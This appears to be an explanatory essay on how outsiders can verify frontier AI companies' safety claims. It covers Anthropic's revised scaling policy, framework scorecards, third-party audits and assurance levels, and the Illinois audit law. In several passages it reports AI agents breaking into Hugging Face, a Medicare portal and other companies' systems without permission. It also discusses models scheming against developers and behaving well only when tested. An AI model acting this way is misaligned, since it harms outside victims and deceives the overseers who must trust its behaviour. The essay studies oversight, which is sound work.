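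Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also issues a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

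Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected its thresholds to give it a clear point at which to tell governments and rivals that a danger had arrived, but its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not tell whether they had crossed. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards that its highest levels would have required were probably beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

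Critics mostly accept that these difficulties are real. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with stronger safeguards and with getting its rivals to write frameworks. But he complains that the company has replaced barriers to releasing a model with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

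People also dispute what Anthropic had promised. An employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times, in explicit conversations, that the policy did bind the company and that outsiders should hold it accountable.

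Both accounts can be true, and together they show a weakness in the argument that outsiders can hold a company to a published promise. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to rewrite it. Publication did make the retreat visible. Anthropic posts its old versions, marks most of the changes and explained this one at length, so critics could say exactly what it had dropped. The change damaged the company's reputation, though evidently not enough to deter it.

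The new public goals have a different weakness, which is that Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met them. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding ways around its own filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated attack system and comparing the results with those of bounties it ran between April and September. The goal was specific and had a date, and the comparison could have shown that Anthropic had fallen short. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. Another goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and launching them was enough to meet it.

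In November 2026 Anthropic crossed one of its own thresholds, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced this in a filing to the American financial regulator before selling shares to the public. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had published a document with its newest model concluding that the model had not reached the threshold. Declaring a threshold crossed before any single model has clearly crossed it is cautious, but it also pleases investors who hope for rapid progress. A company also faces legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, but not for a misjudged blog post. The episode is therefore weak evidence that voluntary publication alone produces candour.

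### OpenAI's framework and its rivals

Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

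The clause ties the standard to the least careful capable rival, on the grounds that one company's restraint protects nobody if the same dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. If OpenAI were at 80 on an invented scale of safeguard strength and a rival released a similar model at 50, OpenAI could drop to 55 and satisfy every condition, since the danger at 50 already exists. A third company with the same clause could then lower its safeguards too. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against their competitors in this way, and warn that standards could weaken collectively. Anthropic's old warning that it might drop commitments if others did not match them had a similar effect, except that dropping them required a new version of the policy.

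When OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face break-in, it had not yet written the Critical standard that Astra's safeguards might have to meet. Anthropic had likewise defined its lower safety levels in detail and deliberately left the higher ones mostly blank until it knew more. Both companies had good reason to wait, because nobody in 2023 could have specified protections for a model that did not exist. As a result, though, each company wrote or rewrote its most important rules when a powerful model was close and it was clear what it would have to give up under a strict rule.

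An outsider who sees a rule change at such a moment needs to know why it changed. Stelling and colleagues found cases in which companies had made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its rules or backsliding. Anthropic keeps such a log, so critics can dispute its stated reasons, though the log doesn't settle whether those reasons are good.

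### What scorers find in the frameworks

When companies publish their safety frameworks, outsiders can compare the companies. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored frameworks on criteria in four areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. For each of their 780 scores, they published their reasoning, the relevant quotation and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagreed could say where.

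For each area, they compared the median company with a "peer ceiling", which combines the best practices of all twelve.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. They could appoint a senior risk officer or set up an internal audit team, as banks do, yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. In analysis, even the best practices were poor, which fits the companies' argument that the science is young.

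Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. For the danger that people lose control of an AI system, most described research they hoped to do rather than protections they would apply. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for their own planning than to outsiders for holding them to account.

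In the December 2025 scores, Anthropic ranked first for a version of its safety framework that still included the commitment to pause. It replaced that version two months later, so anyone who then used the scores to compare companies would have relied on rules that no longer applied.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that also grades what companies do outside their frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss used 33 indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Companies can get credit in the index for good conduct that their frameworks don't mention, but the grades still depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

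Collman, Rogero and Brewer, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but not on its behalf, make a harsher criticism. They examined five frameworks from 2023 and 2025 and compared the companies' task to crossing a minefield. A company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines and allow for those it still can't detect. They argue that the frameworks attempt the first task and almost entirely neglect the last. None of the five stated how much risk would remain after all the safeguards or how much risk the company would accept.

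They show the problem by adding words the companies left out. Where Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards was appropriate for all its current models, they insert "we believe", because the claim rests on tests that could have missed something. Anthropic also promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the risk well enough. They point out that this lack of understanding is no evidence that the risk is small.

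Collman and colleagues argue that even if a company can only guess at the chance of catastrophe, publishing the guess lets others criticise it. They point out that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would stop. Their argument does not depend on their belief, which many readers will reject, that building superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. Stelling and colleagues reached a similar finding in a different way. Anthropic has since moved some way towards their position, saying that its risk reports quantify the risk from all its released models. OpenAI has replaced the 2023 document that they examined.

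### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

Ratings of companies' written rules do not measure whether the companies report their failures, but the incidents of 2026 give some evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident, published in August.

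On this account, OpenAI was not hiding the attack when Hugging Face announced it. This weakens the argument that developers know their systems best, because a company can publish only the failures it has noticed. OpenAI's better access later helped it trace what the agents had done. METR examined the same events from outside the company.

The delay was longer in Australia. OpenAI's technology gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but notification came only in September. In the meantime, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model. Anyone weighing that claim before September lacked relevant evidence and could not have known it was missing.

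On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission, as Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* recounts. The tests that led to these incidents dated back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

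A company that discloses a failure also gets to explain it first. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests rather than as evidence that Claude had the wrong goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered the list by citing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests aggressively. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company's concern is sincere, but an outsider can't use them to determine which explanation of the incidents is correct.

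Defenders of self-reporting can fairly reply that much of this is public because the companies published it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all described tests in which their models had reached systems they should not have touched. Mascellino links these disclosures to the Accord's pledge that models will not hack into other systems. If the companies had only suffered for their candour, they might have said less the next time.

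How widely this reply applies depends on why a company would disclose a failure. In the experiments that Eiser and White describe, people lost far more trust in managers who covered up a failure than in managers who admitted one. A company that expects a failure to come out therefore does better to admit it first, and it has reason to expect this after a break-in, because the victim may notice and complain. But many of the failures that matter most to a safety claim have no outside victim. If a company overruled its own safety staff or dropped a test that was going badly, and kept quiet about it, outsiders would have no reason to suspect anything.

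OpenAI faced an accusation of this kind on the day its president signed the Accord. The public learned of internal safety warnings at the company from the *New York Times*, which reported, according to Basu, that OpenAI executives had dismissed them months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

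## The view that independent private reviewers should check developers' claims

A reviewer with access to OpenAI's internal records might have learned of those warnings long before a newspaper did. Supporters of private review think AI companies hold a lot of similar evidence that is relevant to their safety claims but that they will not or should not publish. They want a trusted expert to read it in confidence and tell everyone else which claims it supports.

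Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for independent private review in their January 2026 proposal. They agree with developers that much of the evidence should stay secret, and add that interpreting it often takes an expert. But companies in other industries already show secrets to outsiders on strict terms. Financial auditors see confidential accounts, and penetration testers, hired to break into a company's computer systems, learn where its defences are weak.

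AI auditors could work in similar ways. They could read documents on monitored computers at the company's offices, with only a few auditors seeing the most sensitive material. They could also run tests in a sealed digital environment that prevents them from copying the model and keeps the tests hidden from the company, so that it cannot train the model to pass them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried such software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

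Outsiders may also judge more freely. Safety staff work for a company that wants to release its model, and they may face pressure to narrow their tests or approve it early. An outside auditor has no launch date to meet. An auditor who works with several companies can also find a fault at one and look for it at the others. Brundage and colleagues cite government institutes in Britain and the United States as evidence that outside testing works, because the institutes found problems that developers fixed before release. Such fixes make models safer, but they give the public no new reason to believe the company if nobody hears about them.

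Audits might also help careful companies compete. At present a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. If audits let customers and insurers tell the two apart, the careful company would win business. But if only careful companies commission audits, they bear a cost their rivals avoid.

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, rather than governments, to carry out the audits. They doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they worry about giving a single institution too much power over AI. Public authorities would still set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, so the proposal overlaps with the view that the state must supervise reviewers.

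### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues set out eight principles for audits. These concern which risks an audit covers, how much of the company it examines and how much assurance it gives, as well as access, monitoring, independence, rigour and clear reporting.

They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

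Auditors should examine the whole company because they can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the danger. A company's public chatbot may be well defended while its staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. Strong filters on the public service also offer no protection if someone steals the model's files and runs them without the filters. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. To avoid them, an auditor would look at the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making.

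Checking a developer's claims requires access to staff and to material such as training logs, records of computing power and meeting minutes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors do. Grossman and Milgrom's argument about silence rests on the same reasoning, which an auditor can apply more reliably than the public can because the auditor knows what the company refused to show.

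Independence means, among other things, that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that their pay doesn't depend on the result. To keep the audit rigorous, auditors choose their own methods and ideally record their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so they can't adjust the standard afterwards. Their report states what they examined, how much assurance it gives, what they concluded and why. The public may get a redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full one.

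### How much the auditor takes on trust

Audits can vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to assume.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor assumes | What the audit could miss | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | Abilities that only skilled testing reveals; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
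| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | The areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
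| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Almost nothing on the company's word | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

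At AAL-1, an auditor might test a model for three weeks and report no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit would probably reveal abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first audits at this level.

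At AAL-2, auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read its decision records, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could therefore catch a company that published only its favourable results, which an AAL-1 auditor would probably miss.

An AAL-3 auditor could examine any part of the company and would track its computing power, since a large hidden training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and involves unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and taking apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

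How much a reader can learn from a favourable audit depends on what they suspect. An AAL-2 audit would probably have exposed carelessness, so a reader who thinks the company is honest but possibly careless can learn a lot from it. A reader who suspects determined fraud learns much less, because the auditor would probably have passed a fraudulent company too.

Few members of the public are likely to ask which level an audit reached. Many people think a clean financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. If people misunderstand AI audits in the same way, the word "audited" could lead them to trust a company more than the audit justifies.

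### Who checks the auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit body for AI. It would write standards for the government to approve, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might also run a public tracker showing each company's policies, auditor and latest results.

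Until such a body exists, a reviewer's main reason to be careful is its reputation, which suffers only if someone notices its mistakes. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to admit several reviewing organisations and to let them reveal where they disagree with one another or with company staff. This could help, because a careless reviewer is easier to spot when another has examined the same evidence. The letter also asks that reviewers keep full editorial control over their reports and have no other significant business with the companies.

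### How to review compliance with a framework

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors still lack an accepted and sufficiently detailed standard. Reviewers could instead check whether a company follows its own rules. They then do not have to decide how much danger is acceptable, and the company can hardly object to a standard it wrote.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explores how such a review could work. It argues that reviews can make companies follow their frameworks more closely and can reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are the expense, the risk that confidential information leaks and the damage to a company's reputation if the reviewer finds a lapse. The paper poses six design questions:

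1. Who conducts the review?
2. What information can the reviewer use?
3. How does the reviewer assess compliance?
4. What does the public learn?
5. How do the findings affect the development and release of models?
6. When does the review take place?

For each question, the paper suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach, so a company could start small and expand its reviews later.

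These choices depend on one another. An accounting firm may be good at checking records but unable to tell whether a biology test was done properly, while AI specialists may have the opposite problem. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole review. What the public learns also depends on who the reviewer is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, notes that developers, government agencies and independent researchers follow different disclosure norms because their positions and interests differ. Two equally thorough reviews could therefore look very different to the public.

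### One missed test under three reviews

Suppose a company's framework requires staff to test every new model before release for its ability to help build biological weapons. In March they test an early version, which scores well below the threshold. They then train the model further and release it in May without repeating the test. The release checklist still lists the biology test as complete.

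The three reviews in this table are as invented as the company, but they answer the GovAI paper's six questions with increasing ambition.

| | Light review | Deeper review | Most thorough review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A general consultancy | A consultancy and an AI testing specialist | Several teams, including biologists |
| Information | Documents the company selects | Test logs and staff interviews as well | Any relevant record or employee |
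| Assessment | Is there a document for every required step? | Did each step happen, and how serious was any lapse? | The same, plus the causes of each lapse |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the lapses | The full report, minus dangerous details |
| Effect on decisions | None | The company must respond to its board | The release waits until the company fixes the lapse |
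| Timing | Once a year | After each release | Before each release |
| **What it reveals about the missed test** | Nothing, because the checklist looks complete | The company released an untested version | The final version is untested, in time to test it |

The light reviewer sees a test report and a completed checklist, and passes the company. The deeper reviewer also sees the test log, and can easily compare the version it names with the version customers received. The most thorough reviewer makes the same comparison before the release and can ask why nobody repeated the test. If managers were in a hurry, other tests may have suffered too.

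The light review would catch a company that had no record of the test, and staff may take more care when they know someone will check. But it also produces the most flattering result. A company that chose the deeper review would have to admit a lapse, while an equally careless rival could announce a clean light review. Because people react strongly to bad news, the more open company might lose public trust even though its statements deserved more belief.

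None of the three reviewers has to assess the quality of the biology test. If the test measured only textbook knowledge, a company could run it on time for every release and pass every review without learning whether its models were dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare the company with the law and industry best practice. That would expose a framework much weaker than its competitors', but where the whole industry's practice is poor, the auditor has to rely on expert judgement.

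### Checking specific safety claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers first state their safety claims and that outside evaluators then try to verify or falsify them. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, limits these principles to scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. The first is that training did not reward the model for subverting the developer. The second is that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so. The third is that the model never tried to do so during internal use. The fourth is that the developer would notice if the model ever reasoned its way towards subversion.

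An evaluator could refute the claim about internal use by finding a single attempt in the company's records. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the evaluator would have to know that the company's monitoring covered every use of the model and would have detected an attempt. The last claim asserts roughly this, and if it fails, a clean record of internal use shows very little. An outsider who reads only a general verdict that the model is safe cannot see that one claim depends on the other. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess much the same four claims.

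Until recently, most outside testers examined a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as how it responds when a model does something alarming. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, so its good behaviour may not last. Apollo says tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

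Apollo Research therefore also proposes assessments of the training process. Evaluators would examine earlier versions of the model, the behaviour that training rewarded, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. But its account of what late testing misses doesn't depend on who does the work, and the developer's training records are the obvious place to look for the missing evidence.

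METR's incident investigations, which Tom's Guide describes, work backwards from a failure, so they can reveal dangers that nobody expected. An evaluator who checks a list of claims may miss these dangers because they aren't on the list.

Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions. For example, even a thorough review of the missed biology test would change nothing if the company could read it and release the model anyway.

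### What developers want from outside reviewers

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published the most detailed statement of the developers' position. The Forum accepts that outside reviewers can strengthen safety claims, but holds that their work complements a company's own safety work rather than replaces it. Its member companies decide when to bring in reviewers, and how deep the review should go, based on what they think will produce the most useful results. A model far from any dangerous threshold might need only a narrow check, while one near a threshold might need outsiders to repeat the company's tests and run their own.

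Besides having outsiders repeat a test, a company can ask them whether it measures the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of hacking exercises, which may test a model's ability to attack real systems or only its skill at puzzles. A reviewer of the invented company could have asked the same question about its biology test. Outsiders can also examine the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. The Forum lists several common errors in these arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, citing only the favourable results and assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks.

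Outsiders sometimes only add expertise or staff to the company's own testing, which the Forum calls supplementation. This can improve the tests, but the Forum says it is less about evaluating the company's claims. A statement that a company "worked with outside experts" could therefore mean that the experts checked its conclusions or that they helped produce them.

The Forum's caution is reasonable because few organisations can do this work well, repeating a full set of tests is expensive, and a company's own staff know its systems best. But its members are the companies under review, and its approach lets them decide whether and when a review happens and how deep it goes. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor choose the methods and widen the review when something looks wrong. That freedom matters most when a company already suspects where its weakness is, because a company that sets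 the scope could commission a rigorous review of everything else.

### The risk of box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into checklists, as they sometimes have in finance, where auditors can follow every procedure and miss a serious problem. The risk comes partly from having auditors follow similar steps, which outsiders need in order to compare companies. Once companies know the steps, they can prepare for those and neglect the rest. Auditors are also drawn to whatever is easiest to document, which in the invented company was the completed checklist.

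The proposed remedy combines a standard process with open-ended attempts to break the company's safeguards, as in penetration testing. An attacker who doesn't follow a script is harder to prepare for, though the results depend on the attacker's skill.

Even a skilled and independent auditor has limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Huo that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the auditing proposal, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that a result at one level may not hold at another. For example, an AI agent may perform well in the laboratory but slow down the people who use it. They also note that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on other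 AI agents to search the records for harmful actions. The investigators acknowledged that this method has limits and biases.

For now, reviewers can report what a company did more reliably than they can predict what its model will do. They can show that a company released an untested version by checking dates and version numbers, but a finding that a tested version is safe depends on how well the test represents real-world conditions.

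### When findings expire

According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. An auditor might find that a chatbot offers little help with cyberattacks, and the company might then connect it to the web or relax one of its filters. In an early account of its approach to testing, AISI listed changes that could call for a new test. These included new tools such as web access, special training for particular tasks, and the ability to handle longer texts. The list also included changes made outside the developer, such as another company's new software that lets users get more out of the same model.

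Brundage and colleagues would tie every finding to specific conditions, such as the version of the model and the filters in place. A material change would suspend or downgrade the finding pending review. Reviewers would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happened, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change constantly.

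Under a similar rule in aviation, an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the original requirements. But AI companies update their products far more often, and a model's behaviour can shift gradually. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If every small update suspended a finding, companies would rarely have a valid one. But if only large updates did, a company could avoid suspension by making a large change in several small steps.

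## The view that public authorities must require and supervise the review

A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can keep releasing models after the auditor withdraws an outdated finding. It can also refuse the review, limit it to a part of the business it feels sure about, or end the contract when the questions become awkward. People who want public authorities in charge see this as a weakness of all private review, however good the reviewer, because the reviewer gets only what the company agreed to in the contract. A legislature can make the review compulsory, penalise a company for misleading statements and attach consequences to the reviewer's findings. A state's lawyers can also demand documents that the company would rather withhold.

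A legal duty would also help careful companies, because their rivals would have to pay for audits too. This may be partly why OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Illinois bill that became the first American law to require audits of the largest AI developers. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill passed the state House 110 to 0.

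Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, also expected it to affect public trust. He told the Daily Herald that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by "building safeguards, so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe". Pew's 2025 survey suggests that government safeguards may not build trust in AI as easily, since most Americans had little confidence in the government to regulate it.

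### Why some sceptics think voluntary review could do harm

Some supporters of public oversight think that voluntary review is worse than none, because it gives companies credibility they have not earned. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that an audit without clear standards can give false assurance and help hide the practices it was supposed to expose.

The earlier example of Bayes' rule helps to estimate the size of the problem. Its invented reviewer passes 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and one pass raised an outsider's confidence that a model was safe from 60 to 87 per cent. Suppose the developer quietly hires three such reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. An unsafe model now has a 49 per cent chance of producing a favourable report (1 − 0.8³), and a safe one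 is almost certain to. The published pass therefore justifies only about 75 per cent confidence. Outsiders who don't know about the other two reviewers will still be 87 per cent confident, about 12 points more than the evidence supports.

This harm occurs only if voluntary reviews impress people, and experiments with seals on AI systems suggest that seals often don't unless people already trust the issuer. Voluntary reviews may have more effect on legislators, who could take them as a sign that no law is necessary. But a compulsory review can mislead in the same way if its standard is weak, and people may give more weight to a legal requirement than to a private contract, so it matters what the laws require.

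### What the existing laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. The three laws share definitions and much of their structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and gives the European Commission powers of its own.

| Law | Which developers | What outsiders review | Who picks the reviewer | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty | Start |
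|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | The company | The public and the state, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | The same | Nothing compulsory | The company, if it wants a review | The public, in summary | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
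| New York RAISE Act | The same | Nothing compulsory | The company, if it wants a review | The public, in summary | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Compliance and systemic risks, when the Commission decides to evaluate a model | The Commission | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

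The American laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so they cover almost every major company. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

In California, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it uses outside assessors, and must state how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it could comply while using them very little. An earlier draft of the California law, SB 53, would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. Neither California nor New York law has an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate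 Frontier AI*.

### How the Illinois audit would work

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

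The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish the report and a summary of it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. It must keep the full report for as long as it offers a model, plus five years.

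Under the Illinois Act, officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report, and the company may keep its redactions even when officials ask for access. The state that requires the audit might therefore learn no more from it than the public does, unless the Attorney General uses other powers to demand the redacted material. Some summaries overstate what officials will receive. For example, National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists full audit reports as going to the state.

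Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. That description fits the processes a company has chosen. For example, an Illinois auditor could catch the invented company that released a model without repeating its biology test. But the law lets each company define its own thresholds and does not require the auditor to judge whether the test was any good.

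A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the Illinois law had applied in February 2026, Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to commission an audit. Officials cannot use a bad audit as grounds to block a release. They can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and companies have a reason to promise less in their frameworks because the Attorney General could use an auditor's list of breaches as evidence.

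Another clause may do more for credibility than the audit. From 2027, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This makes a reassuring report about an unsafe model less likely, so every reassuring report is slightly stronger evidence of safety. The effect depends on whether officials can detect false statements.

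Public authorities may not hear about some of the most useful evidence. Companies will have to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No one has reported that the Hugging Face break-in caused either. It would probably qualify only if investigators found that the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI might argue that an exception for certain evaluations applied.

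### Licensing the reviewers

Illinois sets conditions for auditors but does not license them. Other proposals would have the government approve private reviewers, usually called independent verification organisations, and supervise their work.

California's SB 813 was an early attempt. In its 2025 form, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and could have withdrawn the designation from any organisation that did the job badly. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification and from which organisation. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. This would have given developers a reason to volunteer, but also a strong reason to prefer a lenient certifier, and an injured person would have lost some protection if the certifier had been careless.

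AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have required any developer to commission an audit. Neither bill became law that year.

The FRONTIER Act would bring licensed reviewers into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards (public summaries of a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the audits.

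Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, proposes that the law set one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leave the methods to competing verification organisations. Reviewers could then update their tests without waiting for a new law, and the state would not have to employ every specialist itself. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field".

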